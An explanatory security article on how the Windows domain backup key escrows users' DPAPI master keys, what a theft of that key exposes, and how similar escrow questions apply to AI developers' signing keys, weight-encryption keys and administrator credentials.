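# Domain backup keys and key escrow for AI developers: recovering access without trusting one person

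## What do Credential Roaming and the domain backup key do?

The central servers of a Windows network hold a pair of cryptographic keys called the domain backup key. It can unlock any user's encrypted secrets after the user forgets a password or an administrator resets it. This makes it a form of key escrow, in which someone other than a key's daily user can recover the key. Organisations accept escrow because losing an encryption key otherwise means losing the data.

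Companies that develop AI models also depend on keys, such as those that decrypt a stored model or sign a software release. Losing a key can lock the company out of its own systems, but if one employee controls the recovery route, that employee can use it to get in without anyone else's approval. The Windows design addresses the risk of lockout, and Microsoft has documented it in unusual detail.

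### Keys, domains and escrow

An encryption key is a string of bits used to turn readable data into unreadable data and back. Symmetric encryption uses the same key for both. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt the result. The holder can also sign a message or file with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A private key used this way is called a signing key.

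Someone who loses a decryption key loses access to the data it protects, but the greater danger with a signing key is theft. *DISA STIG Microsoft Windows Server 2025 v1r1*, US defence guidance copied by the security company Tenable, warns that someone who steals a private key can sign documents and impersonate its owner. To show who owns a key, a certification authority issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to a name. Obtaining a certificate is called enrolment.

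A Windows domain is a group of computers and user accounts that an organisation manages together. Servers called domain controllers check passwords and run Active Directory, which Microsoft's *Windows Client Operating System Protocols Documentation* describes as central storage for identity and account information. A domain usually has several controllers, which copy changes to one another. Domain administrators control the whole domain. They can reset users' passwords and distribute settings to every computer through a system called Group Policy.

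A backup is a second copy, whoever keeps it. It can also be escrow, depending on who holds the means of recovery. Windows XP offered an example of each. On a home computer, the user could create a Password Reset Disk, a removable disk with the only copy of a private key that recovers a forgotten password. This was a backup but not escrow, because the user held the disk. On a computer in a domain, the domain controllers held the means of recovery, so that arrangement was escrow.

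### Moving credentials and reopening them

People confuse Credential Roaming with the domain backup key because both can give a user a working private key on a computer that didn't have one before. Credential Roaming copies a user's keys to the other computers they sign in to. The backup key restores access to keys that the user's current password can't unlock.

Windows keeps a user's certificates and private keys in a profile, a set of folders and settings that belongs to one user on one computer. *Certs On Wheels*, by Jim Tierney for Microsoft's Directory Services team, explains that someone who logs on to several machines can end up with a different set of certificates and keys on each. Deleting a profile may then destroy a key the user still needs to decrypt data. Credential Roaming copies the certificates and private keys to the user's entry in Active Directory, and from there to the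 next domain computer where the user logs on. It also copies the master keys, which are random secrets that the encryption of those private keys depends on.

Administrators turn on Credential Roaming through Group Policy. According to Microsoft's *Credential Roaming*, when a user logs on, the computer compares its local certificates with those in Active Directory and copies the more recent ones in either direction as needed. It then requests any certificates that are still missing. Tierney explains that if the computer made its requests first, it might enrol the user for a certificate that was already in the directory.

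Locking or unlocking the computer also triggers a comparison, as does any change to a local certificate or private key. Microsoft's *Windows: Credential Roaming* gives the delay between enrolment and upload as about ten seconds. The new entry reaches other domain controllers only when the directory replicates, so a user who moves quickly to another computer may not find the new credential there yet.

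What Credential Roaming copies has changed between Windows versions. Windows Vista included stored user names and passwords, but Windows 7 dropped them. Early versions copied every master key, while Windows 8, Windows Server 2012 and updated copies of Windows 7 by default copy only the master keys that protect a roaming private key. Private keys on a smart card don't roam. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee's e-mail encryption key roams to a laptop, but the signing key does not because it is on a smart card.

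Private keys enter and leave Active Directory as the same ciphertext, which Credential Roaming cannot decrypt. On domain controllers running Windows Server 2003 Service Pack 1 or later, Microsoft also hides the relevant fields from other ordinary users, because anyone who could download the ciphertext could keep guessing the password for as long as they liked. A different component decrypts the keys on the new computer.

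### How DPAPI protects a secret

That component is the Windows Data Protection API (DPAPI), part of Windows since Windows 2000. It gives applications one function to protect data and another to unprotect it. An application passes in a secret and gets back an encrypted package, which the application must store itself. Microsoft's *Windows Data Protection* (2001), a white paper by researchers at NAI Labs, describes the three layers of keys behind these functions in Windows XP.

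The outermost is a key that DPAPI derives from the user's password. Passwords make poor keys, for reasons that *Public Key Cryptography Standards* (2012) gives in its account of password-based encryption: conventional ciphers cannot take a password directly as a key, and people choose passwords from a fairly small range. The remedy is a key derivation function, written as

DK = PBKDF2(P, S, c, dkLen)

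where P is the password, S is a random value called a salt, c is the number of iterations and dkLen is the length of the key that comes out. In Windows XP, P was a hash of the logon password (a fixed-length fingerprint, computed with the SHA-1 algorithm), S was 16 random bytes and c was 4,000. An attacker therefore had to do 4,000 rounds of work to test each guess. Administrators could raise the count but could not take it below 4,000. The salt and the count are not secret, and DPAPI stores both unencrypted.

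The password-derived key encrypts the master key, a string of 512 random bits. DPAPI adds a check value that exposes tampering and saves the result in a master key file in the user's profile. According to the white paper, the name "master key" is slightly misleading, because the master key never encrypts anything itself and is instead used to derive the keys for the innermost layer.

That layer is the session key, which encrypts the application's data. For each item, DPAPI generates 16 random bytes and hashes them together with the master key. It then mixes in any secret the application has supplied and derives a session key from the result. After encrypting the data, DPAPI discards the session key and returns the ciphertext, the 16 random bytes and an identifier for the master key to the application. To decrypt, DPAPI finds the master key by its identifier and derives the session key again.

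Burzstein and Picod reverse engineered DPAPI in *Recovering Windows Secrets and EFS Certificates Offline*. They point out that its layers let users change their passwords without replacing all the keys underneath, and let Windows renew the master key without requiring a new password.

DPAPI renews a user's master key every three months, so that an attacker who obtains one key cannot decrypt everything the user has ever protected. The renewal happens only when an application calls DPAPI. DPAPI keeps every old master key because it has no record of the encrypted data it has returned to applications, and so cannot determine whether any of that data still depends on an old key. An account in regular use for five years would have about twenty master keys, and losing any one of them could make some old file unreadable.

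Master keys remain accessible after an ordinary password change because the user supplies the old password along with the new one. According to the white paper, DPAPI re-encrypts every master key at that moment. Burzstein and Picod found that Windows re-encrypts only the latest key or keys, and they suspect that Microsoft wanted to spare users a long wait. For older keys, Windows relies on a "Credential History" file, which both sources describe. The file stores hashes of previous passwords, protected by the current one, and DPAPI can work back through them until one decrypts the master key it needs.

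Some of the 2001 details are out of date. Windows XP used the Triple-DES cipher and SHA-1. Burzstein and Picod report that Vista kept both but raised the iteration count to 24,000, and that Windows 7 moved to the AES-256 cipher and the SHA-512 hash, with an iteration count that varied between computers. The three layers remained through these changes. In *Crypt32.dll Encryption Algorithm*, Jacen Wang of Microsoft's external staff told Kanase (2024) in November 2024 that AES-256 and SHA-512 were still the defaults.

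### The second copy of the master key

In a password reset, unlike a password change, the administrator sets a new password without knowing the old one, so nobody present can decrypt the master keys and re-encrypt them. The user can log on but cannot read anything that DPAPI protected before the reset. According to Microsoft's support article *How to troubleshoot the Data Protection API (DPAPI)*, setting the password back to the old one restores access, but this doesn't help a user who has forgotten it.

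In a domain, DPAPI prepares for this by making two encrypted copies of each master key when it creates the key. One is the password copy already described. For the other, the domain copy, DPAPI encrypts the master key with the public half of the domain backup key. Both copies are stored in the same master key file in the user's profile, and the private half of the backup key stays with the domain controllers. According to Microsoft's *DPAPI backup keys on Active Directory domain controllers*, Windows generates the backup keys once, when an organisation creates the domain; Microsoft does not support rotating them, and domain administrators have access to them by default.

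By default, current versions of Windows will not create a master key that the domain cannot recover. Microsoft's *DPAPI MasterKey backup failures when RWDC isn't available* deals with offices where the only domain controller on site is read-only, a type that by design stores no secrets. If a user who has no master key yet logs on to a new computer there, DPAPI tries to reach a writable controller to make the backup. If it can't, it does not create the key. Saving a remote-desktop password then fails without any visible error, and Outlook cannot create a mail profile. Before an update in 2014, Windows would have made a purely local backup instead. Administrators can restore that option where they are prepared to lose data.

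### ServerWrap and ClientWrap

The computer and the controller communicate using the BackupKey Remote Protocol, which has a published specification. Its central operation is wrapping, or encrypting one key under another. The protocol has two forms, and Microsoft's *3.1.4.1 BackuprKey(Opnum 0)* defines two requests for each. In ServerWrap, the client (the user's computer) can ask a controller to wrap or unwrap a secret. In ClientWrap, it can ask for the domain's public key, or ask the controller to unwrap something the client wrapped with that key.

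ServerWrap is the older form and the only one in which Windows 2000 computers could wrap a secret. The client sends the master key itself to the controller over the network. Microsoft's *3.1.4.1.1 BACKUPKEY_BACKUP_GUID* gives the steps that follow:

1. The controller retrieves a symmetric key of 256 random bytes, which all controllers in the domain share through replication.
2. It looks up the security identifier of the calling user, the permanent number by which Windows knows an account.
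3. It generates fresh random values and combines them with the shared key to produce two temporary keys, one for encryption and one for a tamper check.
4. It encrypts the user's identifier and the master key together, using the RC4 cipher.
5. It sends the wrapped result back to the client.

ClientWrap moves the wrapping to the user's computer. The client fetches the domain's public key from a controller and can keep it, so it can wrap later secrets without contacting a controller again. Microsoft's *3.2.4.1 Performing Client-Side Wrapping of Secrets* describes a package with two encrypted parts. The client uses the domain's public key to encrypt the first part, which contains the master key and a new temporary key. It uses the temporary key to encrypt the second part, which contains the user's security identifier. An unencrypted label identifies the key pair that can open the package.

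Unwrapping reverses this and adds a check of the user's identity. Microsoft's *3.1.4.1.4 BACKUPKEY_RESTORE_GUID* describes how the controller uses the label to find the right private key, then decrypts the part containing the master key. That part also contains a temporary key, which the controller uses to decrypt the other part and read the user's identifier. If the identifier matches the account logged on at the other end of the connection, the controller returns the master key; otherwise it returns an error. Because the check doesn't use the old password, recovery works after a password reset, but anyone who can log on as the user can pass it.

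With ServerWrap, a controller handles the unprotected master key whenever it wraps or unwraps the key, but with ClientWrap it does so only during a recovery, which many master keys never go through. Later Windows clients try ClientWrap first. They used to fall back on ServerWrap if they could not fetch the public key. According to Microsoft's *7 Appendix B*, which covers products up to Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, they have not done so by default since a security fix with a 2022 identifier.

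The same appendix shows that the domain copy has changed less than the password copy. Windows still uses the older ClientWrap format, which relies on Triple-DES, unless an administrator selects the newer one. Triple-DES protects only the user's identifier in the package, so its use matters less than it may seem. The domain's RSA public key encrypts the master key.

The controller does not keep the wrapped secret in either form of the protocol. Microsoft states in its overview of the protocol that the server "does not actually perform remote backup of secrets". The server wraps the secret or supplies the key for wrapping it, and the client must store the wrapped copy until it needs it. The word "backup" in the key's name is therefore misleading. A controller can unwrap any domain copy that a user's computer presents, but it cannot replace a missing one. If a disk failure destroys the only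 master key file, the domain backup key cannot recover the master key.

*A Taxonomy for Key Recovery Encryption Systems* gives general terms for these roles. A recovery agent manages the keys that make recovery possible, and a "data recovery field" accompanies the encrypted data. Here the controllers act as the recovery agent and the domain copy serves as the field, though it accompanies the master key rather than each piece of data.

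Credential Roaming uploads whole master key files, which contain the domain copy, to Active Directory. A domain that uses the feature therefore stores the wrapped master keys and the key that unwraps them in the same database, whereas the protocol alone would have kept them separate. The user benefits because the failure of a single disk no longer destroys the only domain copy.

### One key, two computers and a password reset

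Suppose an employee, Dana, has a desktop and a laptop in the same domain, with Credential Roaming switched on, and needs a certificate to read encrypted e-mail.

Dana logs on to the desktop and enrols for a certificate. The desktop generates a key pair and sends the public half to the certification authority, which returns the certificate. DPAPI encrypts the private key with a session key that it derives from Dana's master key. The desktop now has the certificate, the encrypted private key and a master key file containing the password copy and domain copy of the master key. Dana knows the password. The domain controllers hold the private half of the domain backup key and nothing that belongs to Dana.

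About ten seconds later, Credential Roaming copies the certificate, the encrypted private key and the master key file into Dana's entry in Active Directory. The domain controllers now store all three, still encrypted.

When Dana logs on to the second computer, a laptop, it downloads the same items. The master key file has to come first, because the private key can't be decrypted without it. DPAPI derives a key from the password Dana has just typed and uses it to decrypt the copy of the master key protected by that password. It then derives the session key again and decrypts the private key, so Dana can read the mail. Both computers and the directory now have the same encrypted files. Only the public half of the domain backup key has been used, when the desktop created the master key.

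Some weeks later Dana forgets the password, and an administrator resets it. Dana logs on to the laptop with the new password and the files are all still there, but Dana cannot open the password copy of the master key because it still depends on the old password. The administrator knows the new password, at least until Dana changes it, but not the old one. Only the private key on the controllers can now open the master key, and the laptop has the domain copy it would need to send them.

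**Recovery.** DPAPI on the laptop tries the password copy and fails. It then finds a writable controller and connects with Dana's new credentials over an encrypted channel, which Microsoft requires of every client. It sends the domain copy to the controller, which decrypts it, confirms that the identifier inside is Dana's and returns the master key. The controller briefly holds the master key in readable form, but Dana's e-mail key stays on the laptop throughout. Windows can log the attempt, successful or not, as the event defined in Microsoft's *4693(S, F): Recovery of data protection master key was attempted*.

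After the recovery, the laptop encrypts the master key under a key derived from the new password, replacing the useless password copy. Dana can decrypt the private key again, normally without noticing the recovery. When Credential Roaming next runs, the updated master key file should reach Active Directory and then the desktop. If the desktop has only the old file, it can recover the master key the same way, using the domain copy in that file. The controllers still have the private half of the backup key.

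The recovery step can fail. Microsoft's *You cannot access DPAPI data after an administrator resets your password* describes domains that had backed up master keys on controllers older than Windows Server 2003 and later upgraded to Windows Server 2012. After a reset, an incompatibility in how controllers handled authentication prevented users from retrieving their master keys, so they could not access their certificates' private keys. Some users had the same problem after changing their own passwords. Until then, affected users would have had little reason to suspect a fault, because everyday decryption uses the copy of the master key protected by the user's password, not the backup.

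## Who can use the domain backup key, and what follows if it is stolen?

Microsoft tells organisations to treat the domain backup key as "one of the most highly confidential pieces of information" in the directory. By default, only domain administrators have permission to read it, and any one of them can do so alone. Microsoft documents no requirement for a second person to approve either a recovery or access to the key itself.

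### Who can reach the key in practice

People who aren't domain administrators can also reach the backup key. Every domain controller has a copy of the directory database, which contains the key, so anyone who can take over a controller or copy its disk may be able to get the key.

ANSSI's *Remediation of Active Directory Tier 0*, a March 2025 guide from the French national cybersecurity agency, names several groups in that position. Backup operators can back up a domain controller and extract secrets from the backup. Server operators administer the controllers directly. Print operators can load printer drivers onto them, and a malicious driver could extract secrets. Many controllers run as virtual machines, so the staff who manage the host software can read a controller's disk or memory. Antivirus consoles and update servers can run code on the controllers they serve.

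To find everyone with this kind of power, ANSSI recommends starting with the controllers and adding whatever can control them, then whatever can control those additions, until the list stops growing. Microsoft advises giving each user the least access they need and guarding backups of the directory as carefully as the controllers.

The advice about backups matters because the key never changes, so a years-old backup contains the same key as last night's. Credential Roaming makes such a backup more useful to a thief by storing users' master key files and encrypted private keys in the same database as the backup key. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Mandiant had seen APT29, a Russian hacking group, querying a directory field that Credential Roaming uses.

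### Does administrators' access add any risk?

With Credential Roaming, domain administrators can read every user's roamed master key files and credentials, even where the directory hides those fields from other users. Microsoft concludes in its documentation of the feature that this "is not a security risk", because an administrator could also reset a user's password, log on as that user and reach all of the user's information.

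The reasoning holds for an organisation that already trusts its administrators with everything, because hiding encrypted files from someone who can take over the account at any time would protect very little. Microsoft adds that the roamed credentials are encrypted so that only their owner can decrypt them through DPAPI. But administrators can also read the backup key, and can use it to decrypt the roamed files without knowing or resetting the user's password.

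Misuse of the backup key is harder to limit or detect than misuse of password resets. If an administrator resets Dana's password, the old one stops working and Dana will probably ask why. The administrator has to reset each user's password separately, and can do so only while holding an account with the right to reset passwords. With a copy of the backup key, the same person can decrypt the master key of any user whose files they can obtain, on any computer, without contacting a domain controller or alerting the user. The copy still works after the administrator has left and the company has closed the account.

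Microsoft also treats administrators' power to reset passwords as fixed. An organisation that wanted to stop administrators from acting alone would have to restrict that power as well as access to the backup key. Anyone who controls the identity check can obtain the result of the recovery without seeing the key, so one administrator could still reset a user's password, log on as that user and let the controller perform the recovery.

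### What a thief can read

A thief who has the backup key also needs a user's master key file and the data that the master key protects, though both are often in the same profile on the same computer.

Many ordinary applications rely on DPAPI to protect stored secrets. *DPAPI Backup Key Compromise Pt. 1* (2025), from the security company SpecterOps, lists passwords and cookies saved in Chrome and Edge, Outlook account passwords, saved remote-desktop credentials and stored login tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Brown's *Critical Confusion*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, adds certificate private keys and VPN credentials. Several of these give access to systems outside the Windows domain, so the damage can spread well beyond it.

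A private key on a smart card stays out of the thief's reach, because it never enters the user's profile or the directory.

### Why a replacement key doesn't undo the theft

The usual response to a stolen key is to rotate it, which means replacing it and no longer relying on the old one. Microsoft supports no way to rotate the backup key, so the key normally lasts as long as the domain. Microsoft's protocol specification allows other developers to write software that creates a new backup key and makes it the domain's preferred one, and unofficial methods of doing this exist. Brown warns that older applications may keep referring to the old key, which can leave data inaccessible.

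SpecterOps explains that replacing the stolen key, even without error, would leave the domain exposed. Windows would wrap new master keys with the new key, but every existing master key file would still contain a copy wrapped with the stolen one. To fix this, the organisation would have to decrypt every user's master keys on every computer and wrap them again. A mistake could destroy a user's access to old data or leave some master keys that the thief could still decrypt.

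Rewrapping does not protect master key files that a thief has already copied. Suppose a thief copies the backup key and Dana's master key file in March, and the company replaces the backup key and rewraps every master key in April. The stolen backup key still opens the thief's copy of the file, which contains the same master key that Dana's laptop is still using. If the thief can also get the encrypted data, they can decrypt anything that master key protects. That includes a password Dana saves in May, unless DPAPI has already renewed her master key, as it does every three months.

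The company could force the change by giving Dana a new master key immediately. Someone would then have to find everything the old master key protected, decrypt it and encrypt it again. SpecterOps considers this infeasible because DPAPI keeps no record of that data. The thief could also still read any encrypted data they had already taken.

A stolen decryption key is harder to deal with than a stolen password because it still decrypts old ciphertext, and using it causes no error. Once an organisation has changed its passwords, an attacker who tries an old one gets an error, and ANSSI recommends watching for such errors as a sign that the attacker is still present.

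### Rebuilding the domain

Microsoft recommends that an organisation whose backup key has been compromised create a new domain and move its users there. Its reason is that someone who obtained the key probably had a domain administrator's powers and may have used them to set up other ways back in.

Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* explains that malicious changes are hard to remove because all the controllers in a domain share one database, so a change on one spreads to the others, including any the organisation has just reinstalled. Without a record of every change the attacker made, or a backup known to be good, the organisation can never fully trust the directory again. Microsoft suggests building a small new forest (a separate Active Directory installation of one or more domains) and moving the most important users and data there first. It also recommends giving computers a fresh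 installation instead of transferring them.

Restoring a domain from a good backup might remove the attacker's changes, but it would also restore the same backup key, so users' secrets can remain exposed after the intruders are gone. Brown argues that many IT professionals overlook this. The standard recovery plan is to restore from backup, reset privileged passwords and rebuild the controllers, which is adequate only if the attacker never took the backup key. Brown thinks it prudent to assume the key was stolen whenever a sophisticated attacker has breached a controller, because it is in the same database as the password data such attackers usually want. Brown acknowledges that no comprehensive figures are available on how often they take it.

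ANSSI's guide describes rebuilding the existing domain. The recovery team copies the directory to an isolated controller, cleans it there and then replicates it to newly installed controllers. The team also renews a list of secrets, including the password of the account that secures the domain's logon tickets. That list omits DPAPI keys, which appear only among the objects whose access permissions the team should correct. A domain rebuilt this way would therefore keep its old backup key. ANSSI cautions that its measures cover only the routes attackers use most and that a particular attack may call for more, so the omission isn't an argument against Microsoft's advice.

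Moving to a new domain is slow and expensive. Brown estimates several days for a simple domain and several weeks or longer for a large one with many connected systems, and SpecterOps accepts that larger organisations may find it infeasible. The move also doesn't protect data the thief has already copied. The organisation still has to change the exposed passwords and revoke the exposed certificates, and it has no remedy for old encrypted e-mail that the thief can now read.

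### What Windows records

Windows can log a recovery attempt as event 4693, which may appear on domain controllers as well as on users' computers. The event records the account that made the request, its logon session, the master key involved, the server contacted and a status code for the outcome. The recovery key identifier field may be empty. The "Recovery Reason" field holds a hexadecimal code rather than a written explanation, and Microsoft notes that Windows swaps its contents with those of the server field.

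The entry has no field for an approver's name. If an administrator resets Dana's password and logs on as Dana, the entry records Dana's account, and an investigator would have to connect the entry with separate evidence of the reset.

Many domains may have no log entry at all. The older Windows Server edition of Microsoft's *Audit DPAPI Activity* gives the default setting as "Not configured", so the events appear only where an administrator has turned them on. Microsoft's *Appendix L*, a list of events worth monitoring, rates recovery attempts as medium in importance. But Microsoft describes the event as mainly useful for troubleshooting and says malicious activity is difficult to detect from it. Legitimate recoveries routinely follow password resets, and a dishonest one would look much the same.

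Someone who uses a stolen backup key on their own computer doesn't ask a domain controller for a recovery, so they don't trigger event 4693. The theft itself is easier to detect. According to Microsoft, Defender for Identity, a separate security product, raises a high-severity alert when someone uses DPAPI to retrieve the backup key. It covers only controllers that have its sensor installed.

SpecterOps points out that an attacker with full control of a domain also controls its security logs and may have tampered with them. A dishonest administrator could do the same. ANSSI recommends sending logs to a separate server. This helps against insiders only if the domain's administrators cannot alter the logs there.

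### What an institutional escrow would have to change

An organisation that wanted escrow without trusting any single administrator could keep a second route to the data, but it would have to change who can use that route, who holds the key and whether anyone can replace the key. It would also have to give up automatic recovery, because a person who must approve a request needs time to examine it. Dana would notice the recovery and might wait hours or days for it. The organisation would have more choice over how much each key unlocks. One key for everything is simple to manage, but separate keys would limit what a single theft exposes.

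| Property | In the Windows design | In an institutional escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | The backup key can reopen a master key after a password reset | Keep |
| Automatic | A controller checks that the requester is logged on as the user, and no person reviews the request | Change: people outside the requester's control review each request |
| Universal in reach | One key pair covers every user in the domain | Narrow where possible: separate keys for separate systems or purposes |
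| Usable by one administrator | Any domain administrator can read the key or reset a password and log on as the user | Change: several people must act together |
| Not rotatable | Windows generates the key once and Microsoft supports no replacement | Change: plan for replacement from the start and keep a record of what each key protects |
| Held by the people who run the system | The key is on the domain controllers, under the domain administrators' control | Change: a custodian outside the system's administration holds the key or part of it |

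## Which keys does an AI developer depend on, and what happens if one is lost or misused?

An AI developer that wanted to put keys in escrow would first have to decide which ones. Some of its keys are signing keys, whose signatures other people's computers check before they run an app or load a model. Some decrypt stored model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Others are credentials that let staff into the systems that run models for customers. All of these are deployment keys, because they let someone release or run a model or software.

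Losing a key can cause very different damage from a thief using it. A developer can usually replace a lost signing key, but losing the only key to a model's weights could mean losing the model.

### Keys that sign apps

When someone downloads the ChatGPT app for a Mac, macOS checks that OpenAI signed it and that Apple notarized it, which means Apple scanned it for malware. If OpenAI lost the private key it signs with, installed apps would keep working, but OpenAI could not sign an update until it had a new certificate. A thief with the key could sign malware that appeared to come from OpenAI.

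OpenAI faced that risk on 31 March 2026, when an automated workflow for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026) reports that the attackers had hijacked the account of the library's maintainer, and that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in the workflow, which identified a component by a label that could later point to different code, instead of by an exact version, and set no minimum age for new packages.

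OpenAI concluded from the malware's timing and the order of the workflow's steps that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, and it found no sign of misuse. It still announced on 10 April that it would treat the certificate as compromised and replace it.

OpenAI gave Mac users four weeks to update before the old certificate was revoked on 8 May. Revoking it immediately could have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps. OpenAI also worked with Apple to stop anyone notarizing new software under the old certificate. After 8 May, older versions would get no more support and might stop working. On its help page, OpenAI tells companies that allow only approved apps to update any rule that checks the certificate's fingerprint.

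On 13 May, five days after the first deadline, OpenAI announced a second replacement. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that malware in another software library had infected two employees' computers. The attackers used the employees' access to reach source-code repositories that contained signing certificates. This affected OpenAI's signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android, and Mac users had to update again by 12 June. OpenAI had been introducing stronger controls since the Axios incident but had not yet applied them to those two computers.

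OpenAI confirmed that the attackers took some credentials from the repositories. It did not say whether the signing keys were among them or whether it had encrypted the keys it stored there. It found no malware signed with its certificates.

In both incidents, OpenAI could still use its keys, but someone else potentially could too. Ordinary development tools and accounts could reach the keys, so a single compromised package could expose them. OpenAI could recover because it could get new certificates and Apple could make Macs reject the old ones. A Windows domain has no supported way to replace its backup key or make computers reject the old one.

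Attackers can also exploit a developer's signature without having the signing key. *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, October 2026) reports that fake apps on the code-sharing site GitHub used programs with genuine OpenAI and Anthropic signatures to load malware. A signature identifies who made the signed program but does not cover other files in the same download, so better custody of the signing key would not have prevented this.

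### Keys that sign model files

A model usually consists of several files, and changing any of them could change how the model behaves. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, for signing the files together. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. A user can then check the signature and confirm that every file still matches its hash.

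The specification lets developers keep their existing key system. A company can use certificates from its own certification authority, sign its own certificate or use a bare key pair without a certificate. The choice affects how easily it can recover from losing a key. Existing signatures remain valid in each case, but the developer needs a new key for its next model. If it has a certification authority, that authority can issue another certificate in the same name. A developer with only a bare key has to send a new public key to everyone who relied on the old one and persuade them that it is genuine.

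Theft has the same result whichever system the developer chose. The thief can alter a model and sign it as the developer's own.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets people sign files without keeping a signing key. Sigstore's *Security model* describes how the signer's computer creates a new key pair in memory for each signature. The private key never reaches the disk. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that account. An automated system can identify itself in a similar way. The computer signs the file, then records the signature and certificate in a public log whose existing entries cannot be changed. Because the log entry has a signed timestamp, people can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

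A developer that signs this way has no long-lived signing key to lose or place in escrow. It depends instead on the account it signs in with and on Sigstore's root keys, which are held by five people from different companies and academic institutions. Anyone who takes over the account can sign models in the developer's name.

Sigstore's public log can expose a model that a rogue insider releases as if the company had signed it, but it does not prevent the release. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced the first full version of Sigstore's model-signing software, however, presents the log as a way to stop such releases. Sigstore's security documentation makes users responsible for watching the log for certificates they did not request, so misuse may go unnoticed if nobody watches.

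Signatures also protect users only if someone checks them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, two sites that distribute models, had integrated the signing format. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but operators have to set up the check themselves on the servers that download the models. An operator who doesn't would load a model even if its signature were false or missing.

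Many people who run models on their own computers have no developer's signature to check. They use quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory and are usually made by someone other than the original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for such copies. None of the 198 repositories included enough information about how the copy was made for an outsider to reproduce it.

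Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the copies in four repositories that disclosed more than most. At first they could not reproduce any of the main files they tested, but after working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. A developer or converter could make this check practical by publishing more information. A converter could also sign the copy, but a signature would show only who published it, not whether it is faithful to the developer's model.

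### Keys that decrypt stored weights

Someone who copies a model's unencrypted weights can run the model without the developer's permission. In May 2024, OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reached the processors that run the model (The Decoder, *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*). *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, gives a more detailed reference design. It does not describe how Anthropic stores its own models.

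In this design, the encrypted weights can stay in ordinary cloud storage. The model runs inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. A separate key management service holds the decryption key and releases it in four steps:

1. The enclave sends the service a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code the enclave is running and includes a temporary public key.
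2. The service checks the statement against the code that the developer has authorised.
3. If they match, the service encrypts the weight-encryption key with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

In a common variation, the key that encrypts the weights is itself wrapped, and the service holds the key that unwraps it, much as domain controllers hold the key that unwraps a user's master key.

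A key management service lets people use a key without knowing it, as long as they have the service's permission, so the people who control those permissions control access to the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who took over the developer's cloud administrator account could grant themselves permission and decrypt the weights. Administrators' power to reset passwords creates a similar weakness in the Windows design. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a system that aims to keep model keys from the people who run the hardware, but the system does not protect against a compromised administrator of the service that releases the keys.

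The developer could run the key management service on its own machine, where a cloud administrator could not change the permissions, but it would then have to build the service securely and protect its connection to the enclave. It could instead run the service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that models needing the two highest levels of protection defined by RAND, a research organisation, effectively require this second option. RAND designed those levels to resist attackers including state-sponsored groups.

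Keeping the key inside the enclave makes it harder to steal but easier to lose. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key is held in memory and is lost if the service stops. For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also discuss destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted copy is ready. A developer that destroyed those weights and held its only copy of the key in the enclave's memory could lose its model in a power cut.

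A spare copy of the key or the weights would prevent that, but it would also give thieves another target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that insecure backups of the weights may defeat the purpose of encrypting them. Escrow is more clearly useful for a key that encrypts weights than for an app-signing key, because no certification authority can issue a replacement that decrypts the old file.

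If someone steals the key that encrypts the model's weights, the damage is as hard to undo as the theft of a domain backup key. The thief can still use any copies they already have, even if the developer encrypts the weights again or trains a new model.

Other encryption keys need no backup. Cohere, an AI developer, offers a service that processes customers' prompts inside enclaves, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the keys cease to exist when the enclave shuts down. This suits keys that protect data only during processing, but not the only key to a stored model.

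### Credentials for the systems that run models

Administrators need credentials to start, update and stop the servers that run a model. An organisation may also keep an emergency credential in case the normal login system fails. If a developer lost both, the model might keep answering customers while nobody at the company could repair it or switch it off. Another administrator or the cloud provider might be able to restore access, but only if the developer had arranged this beforehand.

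Someone who misused an administrator's credential could shut down, reconfigure or copy the servers, or change the rules for decrypting the weights. Replacing a stolen credential is fairly easy, but the developer would also have to find and reverse the intruder's changes, which may take much longer.

Most login systems also depend on a key that signs tokens. A token is a signed statement of a user's identity, which the system issues after the user logs in and other services accept in place of a password. A thief who has the signing key can get into every account on the services that trust it, rather than the one account a stolen password would open.

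In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key of this kind to read e-mail belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and links it to China. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the group downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

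Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed because it had trouble strengthening the consumer account system that used the key. Staff rotated that system's keys by hand and infrequently. Later in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating them altogether after a major cloud outage that it linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for aging keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

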